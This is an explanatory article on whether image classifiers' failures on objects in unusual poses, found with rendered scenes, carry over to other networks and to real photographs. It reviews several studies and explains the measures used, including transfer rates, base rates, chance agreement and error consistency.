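# Testing whether failures found with hand-made perturbations hold for other networks and natural images

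## What does a failure found in synthetic scenes with one network show?

An image-recognition network is a program that names what a picture shows. Such networks score well on large collections of ordinary photographs but can still go badly wrong when something in the scene is unusual, such as a bus lying on its roof. Researchers often look for these weaknesses in synthetic scenes, which are images made with 3D graphics software, a drawing program or an image generator, because they can turn the bus over at will. A failure found this way is established only for one network and one set of artificial pictures. Researchers need further tests to find out whether it also occurs with other networks and with natural images (photographs of real scenes).

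### Classifiers, training sets and benchmarks

The simplest image-recognition network is an image classifier, which computes a probability for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its answer, and that probability is its confidence. The network consists of layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the output of the layer before. Its architecture is the number of layers, what each one computes and how they connect. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton developed at the University of Toronto in 2012, has about 60 million adjustable numbers.

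Training determines those numbers. A training procedure repeatedly runs the network on pictures from a training set, a large collection that people have labelled, compares the answers with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. A weakness could therefore come from the architecture or the training set, and two networks can share either one without sharing the other.

Researchers compare networks using a benchmark, a fixed set of test pictures with a fixed way of scoring. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition that produced the best-known benchmark for classifiers. The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each with one of 1,000 object categories. Competitors received the training pictures with their labels and the test pictures without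 them, and a server scored their submissions.

A benchmark score is an average over photographs that differ in many ways at once. If a classifier mislabels a photograph of an overturned bus at dusk, the cause could be the position of the bus, the light or the crowd around it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Why researchers render their test images

A renderer is software that computes a picture from a description of a scene, including the shapes of the objects, the images that cover their surfaces, the background, the camera and the lights. An experimenter can change one entry and leave the rest alone. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, argues that this makes a renderer equivalent to laboratory apparatus, and that researchers waste it when they use it only to produce extra training pictures. *3DB* (2021) describes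 a tool built on the same idea, with separate controls for the camera and the object's orientation, and hundreds of backgrounds. Its developers first checked that a classifier could recognise their 3D models in simple poses on plain white. Without that check, a failure in a harder pose could mean only that the 3D model was a poor likeness.

The cleanest way to use a renderer is to compare the same scene before and after a single change, with the scene before the change as the reference condition. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed the same 3D object upright and rotated, with no background in either picture. They reasoned that any drop in accuracy between the two pictures could come only from the rotation, and that a network that stayed accurate could not be guessing from the surroundings. That seems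 right, but rotation can change several things in the picture even though it is a single setting in the renderer. For example, turning a watch away from the camera also hides the face that identifies it.

Diffusion models, which generate images from a text description or a rough layout, produce images that look more like photographs but separate the factors less well. Sarkar illustrated the danger with a small drawing program that had a deliberate fault. Changing the drawing style also changed the object's size, making it 30% larger in a "rough" style and 21% smaller in a "sketchy" one. The fault raised the statistical measure of how strongly a network's errors depended on style from 2.4 to 7.1, and lowered the measure for size from 11.4 to 3.6. Someone unaware of the fault would have attributed part of the effect of size to style. Sarkar also points out that even a flawless renderer can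 test only the factors it has controls for.

### Hand-made perturbations and computed pixel patterns

In a hand-made perturbation, a person chooses what kind of change to make to an image, such as turning an object over, covering part of it, or adding a printed word. This differs from a better-known way of fooling networks, in which nobody chooses the kind of change.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by adding a barely visible pattern, which they computed by maximising the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe. Write *x* for the picture, *y* for its correct label, *θ* for the network's adjustable numbers and *J* for the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient of *J* with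 respect to *x* gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the error. The recipe moves every pixel by the same tiny amount *ε* in its own harmful direction:

*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))*

In their example with GoogLeNet, a Google classifier of the time, *ε* was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the label still changed. They explain that small effects add up. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of *n* pixels, with weights of average size *m*. Shifting each pixel by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by *εmn*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than *ε*.

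Unlike most hand-made perturbations, a pattern of this kind has no name that would help someone recognise it in the street. A photographer can look for an object that is upside down or half out of view, or stage the scene, so hand-made perturbations directly raise the question of whether the same failure occurs in natural images.

A perturbation still counts as hand-made when a computer searches for its exact setting, as long as a person chose what the search may alter. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) searches the parameters of a whole-image transformation for values that fool a classifier. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) searches for ranges of camera angle, such as those from which a classifier reliably recognises a bathtub. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019)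 contrasts pixel attacks, which may change any pixel because all pixels are alike, with rendering, which lets the experimenter change one named property or a chosen few together.

Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. both reported that pixel changes computed to make one network misclassify an image often make other networks misclassify it too. This is not evidence that failures on overturned buses also transfer between networks, because the two kinds of change may depend on different weaknesses.

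### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) carried out one of the most thorough studies of a hand-made perturbation in *Strike (with) a Pose*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, each of an object that a self-driving car might encounter and that matched an ImageNet category. Twenty were vehicles and 10 were other things, such as a traffic light and a park bench. Their source network, where they first found the failure, was Inception-v3, a Google classifier that correctly labels 77.45% of ImageNet's test photographs.

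The perturbation was a change of pose. Six numbers describe a pose, three for the object's position in front of the camera and three for its rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). The program drew all six at random within limits that kept the centre of the object in view, rendered the object against plain grey and recorded the classifier's answer. It repeated this a million times under each of three levels of light, producing three million pictures per object. Because nothing steered the draws towards failure, the share of wrong answers estimates how much of the range of poses the network misclassifies.

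Inception-v3 gave the correct label in 3.09% of poses for the median object, with a range from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. Its answers across the 30 objects included 990 of its 1,000 possible labels. It was typically less confident when wrong than when right, but it still made many errors with high confidence.

The wide range of poses affects how to read the 3.09%. The draws spread the objects evenly over a long stretch of depth, so many pictures presumably showed a small, distant object, and the correct answers clustered near the camera. Some of the failures therefore happened because the object looked small, but other results suggest that size is not the main cause. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that the classifier had got right and redrew one of the six numbers at random, keeping the other five fixed. Redrawing only the pitch made the classifier fail in 83% of cases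 for the median object, against 81% for roll or depth, 69% for yaw and under 50% for a shift sideways or up and down. The smallest change of pitch that broke recognition was typically about 8 degrees. They also ran the random search on balls, which look much the same from every side. The error rate was only 4 to 5% for three footballs but close to 50% for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, though the wrong labels were often forgivable, such as "golf ball".

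The group also steered the search towards a particular wrong label, using estimated gradients with respect to the six pose numbers. For the median pairing of an object with a wrong label, this reached the label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a version of random search. These are still hand-made perturbations, because the search could only move and turn the object, not edit pixels directly.

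#### The check on the renders

A classifier might fail on these pictures because they are artificial, regardless of the pose. To test this, Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object in 36 ordinary views, turning it in steps of 30 degrees at three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of them correctly, slightly above its accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The figure is somewhat inflated because the group had kept only 3D models that the classifier recognised well, and the ordinary views had a white background where the main experiment used grey. Still, the result rules out the explanation that the network cannot recognise rendered objects at all.

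They also paired 116 photographs from the internet with renders. To make each render, they removed the object from the photograph with editing software and placed the 3D model on the same background in the same pose. They judged most of the renders hard to tell from photographs when seen alone. For 56 of the pairs, they also compared the classifier's top labels, which matched in 40 pairs (71.43%) and differed in the other 16.

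Finally, they collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object, and reproduced the poses with their 3D models. The classifier also failed on 98.3% of the renders based on photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's, but it got about 45% right when the photograph looked ordinary. So some photographs of strange poses fool the network, but this test doesn't show how common they are, because the group chose only photographs that had fooled it.

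#### Other networks, and retraining

To see whether the failures carried over to other networks, called target networks, Alcorn and colleagues tested them on 1,350 pictures per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. The median error rate across objects was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50, a much deeper classifier. Both networks usually gave a different wrong label from Inception-v3's. The labels matched in 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's.

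The remaining target network, YOLOv3, is an object detector, which draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels each box. It was trained on MS COCO, a different dataset with only 80 categories, so the group used the 13 objects that both sets of labels cover and that YOLOv3 detects well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified and was correct on 81.03% of those that Inception-v3 had got right. None of these rates means much, however high it looks, until one knows how often the target networks fail on strange poses that nobody selected.

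The group then tried to remove the weakness through training, using AlexNet instead of Inception-v3. They added 30 categories to ImageNet, one for each 3D object, and filled each with 1,300 pictures of strange poses. On new random poses of the same 30 objects, the error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven untrained objects from categories already represented among the 30, such as another school bus, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

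The retrained network had apparently learnt those particular 3D models and little about buses in general. This is weaker evidence of a deep-seated inability than it may seem, because one 3D model per category is very little to generalise from. Alcorn and colleagues also note that the network could have used the grey background to tell the new categories from the old ones. They thought many more 3D objects might help, but no suitable public collection existed at the time.

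These results come from networks of the 2010s (AlexNet dates from 2012 and YOLOv3 from 2018), and networks have improved unevenly since then. Ollikka and colleagues gave five later classifiers an easier test, with only two possible labels for each picture, so that guessing would yield 50%. Average accuracy was 99.6% for upright objects and 67.1% for rotated ones, though nearly half of the rotated pictures had been included because they fooled another network. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both images and text, scored 97.7% on the same rotated pictures, so strange poses do not defeat every network, even in synthetic scenes.

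### Three readings of the finding

The central result, that Inception-v3 fails on about 97% of random poses, does not by itself show that other networks fail too. Training gives each network different weights, so another network might handle the same poses well, and an engineer could switch to it. The results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 suggest that the failure is not specific to Inception-v3, though the way the pictures were selected limits this evidence.

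The failure could instead be specific to networks trained in the same way. People usually photograph buses upright, on their wheels. When Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category for the nearest matches to a failing pose, they found none that looked similar. They suggest that the training photographs leave out uncommon poses, that the networks are fragile even to slight departures from the common ones, or both. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all learnt from the same photographs, so we cannot tell from their agreement whether the cause lies in the data or in something their architectures share. Later tests on 38 networks address this question. If the cause is the shared training, switching to another network with the same training set would gain little.

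The failure could also depend on the images being rendered. The objects floated on flat grey, lit from straight above, and no photograph looks quite like that. Inception-v3's 83.23% accuracy in ordinary views shows that it can recognize rendered objects in familiar poses. But the artificial look might do more harm in strange poses, where the classifier has less information to use. Testing this would require photographing real objects in the same poses, and choosing those poses without first checking which ones make the network fail.

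## What would make such a failure general?

A failure is general if it also occurs in networks and images other than those in which it was found. Reports of such failures are often vague about what recurred. Being precise requires a measure of how much a perturbation harms a single network.

### The paired effect

The paired effect is a network's accuracy in the reference condition minus its accuracy after the perturbation, on the same scenes. Suppose a classifier is tested on renders of 100 objects, upright and then upside down, with everything else the same. It classifies 90 objects correctly when they are upright and 60 when they are upside down, so the paired effect is 30 percentage points.

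Comparing the results for each object in both conditions gives a little more detail. Suppose the classifier names 57 objects in both positions, 33 only when they are upright, 3 only when they are upside down, and 7 in neither position. It fails on 40 upside-down objects, but it also failed on 7 of those when they were upright, so those 7 failures can't be attributed to the rotation. The paired effect depends only on the objects whose result changed, and is a net loss of 30 (33 lost minus 3 gained).

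Another classifier might correctly name 70 objects when they are upright and 55 when they are upside down. It is worse than the first classifier at naming overturned objects, but its accuracy drops by only 15 points when they are turned over. It mainly struggles with the objects themselves, or with rendered images. A network that does badly in the reference condition also has less accuracy to lose, which can make it look robust.

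It helps to start from objects that networks recognise easily. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used 17 3D objects that ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. They turned each object around one axis at a time, in steps of 2 degrees, in front of three backgrounds. Across 38 networks, accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower in the unusual poses than near upright, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. These figures compare two groups of poses rather than matched pairs, but both groups use the same objects and backgrounds.

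### Some failures, an average drop or a worst case

The claim that a network fails on overturned buses could mean any of three things, each needing its own evidence: that the network misclassifies at least one overturned bus, that turning buses over lowers its accuracy on average, or that its accuracy is low at the worst angle.

A single image is enough to show that failures exist if the network names the object correctly in the reference condition and a person can still name it after the perturbation. The researcher may search for that image as hard as they like, but the search then doesn't show how common such images are. For example, the 92% success rate of the steered search by Alcorn and colleagues measures how well the search worked, not the network's error rate across poses.

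To support a claim about the average, researchers have to sample the settings without looking at the network's answers and state the range they sampled from. The range can matter as much as the network. When Abbas and Deny rotated their objects around all three axes at once, accuracy was 6 to 16.5 points lower than with rotation around one axis. When they also shrank the objects, the total drop from usual poses was between 24.5 and 78.2 points, depending on the network. A figure for "accuracy on unusual poses" therefore has to specify which poses were included and how often each one occurred. An average over evenly spread angles is also a poor guide to the error rate on a road, where overturned buses are rare.

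The worst-case claim requires a separate search for every object, and an object counts as correct only if the network recognizes it in every setting tried. Worst-case accuracy can therefore be far below average accuracy. If a network is tested on ten objects at the same ten angles and fails on each object at exactly one angle, a different one each time, its average accuracy is 90% but its worst-case accuracy is zero. At any single angle it still recognizes nine of the ten objects, so "the worst angle" can mean either the worst angle for each object or the single angle that causes the most errors overall. Abbas and Deny used the second meaning when they found that all their networks were weakest at 90 degrees.

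The gap between the average and the worst case also appears in experiments. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) tested rotations and shifts of the whole image and found much higher accuracy under a random change than under the worst one. Adding randomly rotated and shifted images to the training set improved accuracy under random changes but did little for the worst case. A report that this training helped would be true, even though someone able to choose the angle could still fool the network about as easily as before.

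Worst-case accuracy can only fall as the search becomes more thorough, so researchers should show that searching harder would change little. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes such a check for rotations and shifts, which take three numbers to specify. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly. An object's full pose takes six numbers, so a grid with as many steps per number would need about 56 million renders per object. Worst-case claims about 3D pose therefore usually rest on a partial search.

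### The same factor, the same images or the same wrong answer

A failure can also transfer to another network at three levels. At the factor level, the same kind of change lowers the accuracy of both networks. At the image level, both misclassify the same perturbed images. At the answer level, they also give those images the same wrong label.

Factor-level transfer can occur without the other two. Suppose two networks name ten upright objects perfectly. Upside down, network A fails on the bus, the jeep, the tractor and the tank, and network B fails on the chair, the bench, the lamp and the cart. Both have a paired effect of 40 points, but they have no failed image in common, so they cannot share a wrong answer either. When networks fail on different images, their disagreement can serve as a warning, but when they give the same wrong label to the same image, their agreement looks like confirmation.

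Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, provide recent evidence at the factor level. They rendered 5,000 images of each 3D object while varying nine settings of the camera, lights and background, and showed them to 20 networks. For each image they computed the margin

*margin = z(correct label) − highest z among the other labels*

where *z* is the score that the network assigns to a label before it converts the scores to probabilities. The margin is positive when the network is right. They then fitted a regression to estimate how strongly each setting moved the margin. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences in all 20 networks. This says that the networks share a sensitivity, but the regression coefficients cannot show whether the same images fool them. Even the shared sensitivity had limits. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate,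 both on ImageNet and on the renders, but differed markedly in how much the background's colour saturation and the strength of the light affected them.

Ollikka and colleagues found transfer at the image level. They used EfficientNet, a Google classifier, to pick some rotated poses that it labelled correctly and others that it got wrong. Five other classifiers were right on 80.0% of the first group and 54.2% of the second, which is close to guessing because there were only two labels to choose from. However, the wrong option for each pose in the second group was the label EfficientNet had given it, so any classifier that erred there had to repeat EfficientNet's mistake. The test therefore cannot separate image-level from answer-level transfer.

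Two networks that choose among 1,000 labels can fail on the same image but give different wrong answers. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, AlexNet and ResNet-50 generally also misclassified the images that Inception-v3 got wrong, but mostly chose different wrong labels. Part of any overlap in failures may be due to chance.

Research on computed pixel patterns offers a clean way to keep the levels apart. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, count only images that both networks label correctly before the change and that fool the source network afterwards. If *y* is the correct label and *y₁* the source network's wrong one, the target network has three possible results:

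- It answers *y*, so the change did not fool it.
- It answers *y₁*, which they call a "same mistake".
- It gives any other label, which they call a "different mistake".

The definitions apply equally well to overturned buses, and the requirement that both networks start out correct serves the same purpose as the reference condition. But the results may not carry over, because on three datasets with ten labels each, most of the transferred errors were same mistakes, the reverse of what happened with strange poses. The small number of labels is probably not the whole explanation, since *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports the same tendency with 1,000 labels. Waseda and colleagues argue that the computed patterns contain faint features of a particular wrong category, which different networks can detect. A randomly chosen pose is not directed at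 any particular wrong category, which might be why networks then assign different labels.

### Which networks and which images?

A claim that a failure is general has to name the networks it covers. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of work on fooling networks, ranks transfer from easiest to hardest: to the same architecture with different training data, to other architectures for the same task, and to networks for different tasks. Tests on AlexNet and ResNet-50 checked whether the failure of Inception-v3 carried over to other architectures, and tests on YOLOv3, an object detector, checked whether it carried over to a different task. The 20 networks in the study by Galella and colleagues cover many architectures, but all were trained on ImageNet. Their result therefore supports a claim about ImageNet classifiers, and a wider claim would need tests on networks trained on other datasets.

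A paper can find a severe weakness or almost none, depending on which networks it tests. Among the general-purpose models of 2024 that Ollikka and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Opus fell from 92.2% on upright objects to 45.8% on rotated ones, GPT-4o fell from 100% to 84.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 98.0% to 96.6%.

The images need the same care. The collection of Galella and colleagues includes more than 80% of ImageNet's categories of vehicles, furniture and musical instruments but only about 13% of its mammals, so it provides much more evidence about manufactured things than about animals. A claim about photographs might cover the pictures people choose to take, or everything that a car's camera might record, including overturned vehicles that few people stop to photograph. A claim also needs enough networks, objects and photographs to support it.

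### Four possible outcomes

After a source network fails on synthetic scenes, researchers can test other networks on the same scenes and test the source network on photographs with the same kind of perturbation. The table gives the four combinations of results.

| Other networks, synthetic scenes | Source network, photographs | What this supports | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fails | The weakness extends beyond one network and beyond artificial images | The perturbation is so strong that nothing could recognise the object |
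| Fail | Succeeds | Several networks share a weakness on perturbed renders | The photographs show a milder version of the perturbation |
| Succeed | Fails | The source network has a weakness of its own, which also affects real use | The other networks had seen the test objects in training |
| Succeed | Succeeds | The failure belongs to one network and one set of artificial images | The perturbation in the new tests was too weak to show an effect |

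Failures in both tests don't show that the other networks also fail on photographs. Those networks could be failing on the renders for a different reason from the one that makes the source network fail on photographs, so a claim that covers both other networks and photographs requires testing those networks on photographs too.

Abbas and Deny's results show how hard it can be to rule out a milder perturbation as the reason for a smaller drop in accuracy. They tested their networks on frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, compared with a 29.5-point drop on renders. Unusual poses may do less harm in photographs, but the researchers point out that the people filming did not necessarily capture the odd views that a renderer can produce. The ordinary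 photographs also showed different objects, so the 5.2-point difference does not come from a paired comparison.

When other networks succeed, it may be because of their training data. Ollikka and colleagues raise this possibility for Gemini, because the 3D models they used were available online and Google has published little about Gemini's training data.

Testing several strengths of the same perturbation guards against one that is too weak or too strong. The five classifiers of Ollikka and colleagues scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so a study that stopped there would have found few failures to test on other networks. Galella and colleagues had five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train and a chain, that three different networks could not name in any setting. But the objects filled only a few pixels, and one of the networks named all five when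 the camera was closer, so the shared failures overstated how well failures transfer between networks. Differences between networks are easiest to see at intermediate strengths, where the networks still classify some images correctly.

### Does the perturbed image still have a right answer?

In the paired effect, an answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the object's original label. This is fair only if the object can still be identified from the perturbed picture. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, as Abbas and Deny remark, and a hammerhead shark with its head out of sight looks like other sharks. An error on such a picture reveals nothing about the network. Mistaking a cannon for a harp is a better example of a real failure, since a person would probably not do it. Alcorn and colleagues call the task of assigning an arbitrary pose to a category "ill-posed". That is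 a reason not to read their 3.09% as though 100% were achievable.

The direct way to check that an object is still recognizable in a perturbed picture is to show the picture to people. Showing that a network can name the object in an easier pose is not enough, because the view under test could still be unrecognizable.

Ollikka and colleagues did this with 24 people. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering coloured squares then appeared for half a second to interrupt further visual processing, and the participants chose between two labels. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took two seconds on average to answer. The classifiers chose between the same pairs of labels.

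| Viewer | Upright | Rotated | Paired effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | −0.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 9.6 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 20.4 |
| Five classifiers | 99.6% | 67.1% | 32.5 |

People with enough time classified almost every rotated picture correctly, so the pictures contained enough information to do so. On the poses that EfficientNet had got right, people were also close to 100% correct, while the best of the five classifiers reached 82%, so the selection of poses that had fooled EfficientNet does not explain the gap.

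The result depends a good deal on viewing time. After 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly as the classifiers, so a study using only that condition might have concluded that the pictures were too hard for anyone. The two groups also tended to fail on different pictures. Most people avoided the classifiers' mistake of taking a stretcher for a matchstick, but they often confused a jellyfish with a lampshade in a picture that the classifiers got right.

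The human result covers only a choice between two labels. A person who could not have named the stretcher unaided can still see that it is not a matchstick, and the researchers avoided pairs that a non-specialist would find too similar. A test with 1,000 possible labels, or a different question about the same kind of picture, would need its own human comparison. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine openly available models that handle images and text were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had turned. They averaged 37.1% and 39.2% on two tests of how far it had turned, where guessing would give 33.3%. People scored 93.3% and 88.9% on those two tests, so the pictures contained the answers that the models missed.

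## How is transfer to another network measured?

Transfer is usually measured by the transfer rate *Q/P*, where *P* is the number of perturbed images that fool the source network and *Q* is the number of those that also fool the target network. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) describe this as the most popular measure in research on computed pixel patterns. Alcorn and colleagues used it for objects in strange poses.

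Papers use the term "fooling rate" for different measures, which makes results hard to compare. Gu and colleagues use it for *Q/P*, but in their glossary they define it as the share of all images that the target network misclassifies. Other papers use it for the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct.

### The base rate

A transfer rate can be high because the target network shares the source network's weakness, or because the target network fails on most perturbed images anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers can divide the transfer rate by the base rate, which is the target network's error rate on perturbed images that were not chosen for fooling the source network. A ratio above 1 means that the target network fails more often on images that fool the source network than on perturbed images in general, and a ratio of 1 means that it fails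 equally often on both.

Suppose two networks classify 100 overturned objects, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 35 |

Network A fails on 40 of 100 objects, network B fails on 50, and both fail on 35. The transfer rate from A to B is therefore 87.5% (35 of 40), and dividing it by B's base rate of 50% gives a ratio of 1.75. From B to A, the transfer rate is 70% (35 of 50), and dividing it by A's base rate of 40% also gives 1.75. The transfer rates differ only because B makes more errors than A. The ratio is always the same in both directions when all the figures come from one unselected set of images.

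The ratio also has an upper limit. Write *e₁* and *e₂* for the two networks' error rates and *e₁₂* for the share of images that both get wrong. Then

*ratio = e₁₂ / (e₁ · e₂)*

Since *e₁₂* cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger rate. This limit is 2 in the example, 10 for two networks that each err on 10% of images, and only about 1.03 if either network errs on 97%. A ratio close to 1 is therefore evidence that failures are unrelated only if the ratio could have been much higher.

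### The strange poses again

Alcorn and colleagues found that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3. In their retraining experiment, they also measured AlexNet's error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects, which was 99.67%. AlexNet was therefore bound to fail on nearly every pose that had fooled Inception-v3. The ratio of the two error rates is about 1.002, and it could not have exceeded 1.0033 even if the two networks had exactly the same weakness, so the 99.9% figure can't be used to tell whether they share one.

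AlexNet's correct answers are slightly more informative. Its accuracy was 0.33% on random poses and 0.1%, about a third as high, on the poses that had fooled Inception-v3. But for 1,350 pictures of an object, that is four or five correct answers compared with one or two, a difference of about three pictures.

The two error rates are not strictly comparable either. Both are medians over the 30 objects, so their ratio may differ from the ratio for a typical object, and the poses came from separate random draws. Alcorn and colleagues also tested transfer only on pictures that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, although its typical confidence in a wrong answer was about 21%. AlexNet may misclassify these pictures more or less often than it would Inception-v3's other failures.

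Neither the paper nor its supplement gives ResNet-50's error rate on random poses, and the 99.4% transfer rate to ResNet-50 can't be interpreted without it. If ResNet-50 failed on about 97% of random poses, as Inception-v3 did, the ratio of the transfer rate to the error rate would be about 1.026. That is close to the limit of 1.032 and would indicate a strong overlap between the two networks' failures. If ResNet-50 failed on 99.4% of random poses, there would be no overlap beyond chance.

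The supplement has no such error rate for YOLOv3, the object detector, either, but YOLOv3's failures can be compared across two sets of poses. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently got right. So the two networks fail on many of the same poses, despite their different training photographs and tasks. The gap is probably exaggerated, because it compares poses that Inception-v3 got confidently right with poses that it got confidently wrong. In the poses Inception-v3 got right, the object also tended to be near the camera, so some of the agreement may be due to the object's size in the picture.

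YOLOv3's base rate can be estimated from these figures and Inception-v3's accuracy on random poses of each object, which the supplement lists. For the umbrella, Inception-v3's accuracy was 49.88%. YOLOv3 was right on 83.33% of the umbrella poses that Inception-v3 got right and 67.19% of those it got wrong. Weighting these two rates by how often Inception-v3 was right and wrong gives YOLOv3 an accuracy of about 75% on the umbrella. The same calculation for all 13 objects gives an average accuracy of about 29%, which means a base rate of about 71% and a ratio of 1.06. The estimate is rough because it treats the confident answers as typical of all answers.

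The ratio of 1.06 describes the same results as the comparison of 75.5% with 19%, but makes the overlap look much smaller. Inception-v3 fails on most poses of most objects, so the poses that fool it are nearly the whole set, and a target network's error rate on them can hardly differ from its base rate. When the source network fails this often, comparing the target network's error rates on the source network's failures and successes is more informative.

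The average for YOLOv3 also combines failure rates that vary widely between objects. Of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, YOLOv3 failed on 99.7% for the school bus but only 30% for a pair of jeans.

### Shared wrong labels

When two networks fail on almost every image, a shared failure on one image is weak evidence of transfer. A shared wrong label is stronger evidence, because an ImageNet classifier has 999 possible wrong labels for each image. In the pose study, 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matched Inception-v3's label. Unrelated networks would match about 0.1% of the time if their errors were spread evenly over all the wrong labels.

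Networks give some wrong labels more often than others. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single faint pattern that, when added to photographs, changes a network's label for most of them. With GoogLeNet, most of the altered photographs received one of a few "dominant labels". Two networks that favour the same few labels will often agree by chance.

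The chance level can be calculated from how often each network uses each label. Take the pictures of one object that both networks got wrong. Let *sₖ* be the share that the source network gave the wrong label *k*, and *tₖ* the share that the target network gave that label. If the answers were otherwise unrelated, the networks would match on

*chance agreement = Σₖ sₖ · tₖ*

For example, suppose that two networks misclassify pictures of a jeep as follows:

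| Wrong label | Source network | Target network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Barn | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Boat | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The products add up to 33%, which is the agreement expected by chance. If the networks gave the same wrong label to 35% of the pictures, that would be barely more than chance, whereas 60% would mean they were responding alike to particular pictures. Researchers can also estimate the chance level by shuffling the answers. They pair each of the source network's answers with the target network's answer to a different picture of the same object, then count the matches.

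The calculation covers one object at a time because two networks might both tend to call jeeps tanks and umbrellas parachutes, whatever the pose. Pooling the objects would lower the calculated chance level and make this shared tendency look like agreement about particular poses. The tendency may be worth reporting as a separate finding.

Alcorn and colleagues do not report how often each network used each label, so the chance level is unknown. They report that Inception-v3 gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with high confidence. If two networks spread their errors evenly over the same 240 labels, they would match by chance 0.4% of the time. But if both networks gave the same label to half their errors, they would match by chance at least 25% of the time, and ResNet-50's 27.7% could be close to chance. With so many labels in use, 27.7% is probably well above chance, but this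 is a guess without the label counts. They could not make the same comparison for YOLOv3, because few of its 80 categories correspond to ImageNet's 1,000.

### Error consistency

Another way to correct for chance is to count how often two networks are both right or both wrong on the same image, and subtract the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call the result error consistency and calculate it with Cohen's kappa (*κ*), which social scientists developed to measure agreement between people who sort the same items into categories.

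If the networks have accuracies *p₁* and *p₂* and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which both are right is *p₁p₂*, and the share on which both are wrong is *(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*. So

*expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

A *κ* of 0 means that the networks agree as often as expected by chance, a negative value means that they agree less often than that, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. *κ* does not depend on which wrong label each network gave.

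In the example of 100 overturned objects, A's accuracy is 60% and B's is 50%, so the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Both networks are right on 45 objects and both are wrong on 35, so the observed agreement is 0.8. That gives *κ* = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The highest *κ* possible here is 0.8, because networks with these accuracies must disagree on at least 10 of the 100 objects.

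Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 ImageNet classifiers and to people, using photographs that they or earlier researchers had altered in several ways. On 160 pictures reduced to something like line drawings, the most consistent pair of classifiers was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. Their *κ* was 0.793. With accuracies of 24% and 20%, they would have agreed on about 66% of the pictures by chance, but the *κ* implies that they agreed on about 93%.

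Another set of pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these pictures, the average *κ* was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person, and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. So the two networks tended to fail on the same pictures far more than two people did. Geirhos and colleagues caution, however, that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two networks work in a similar way.

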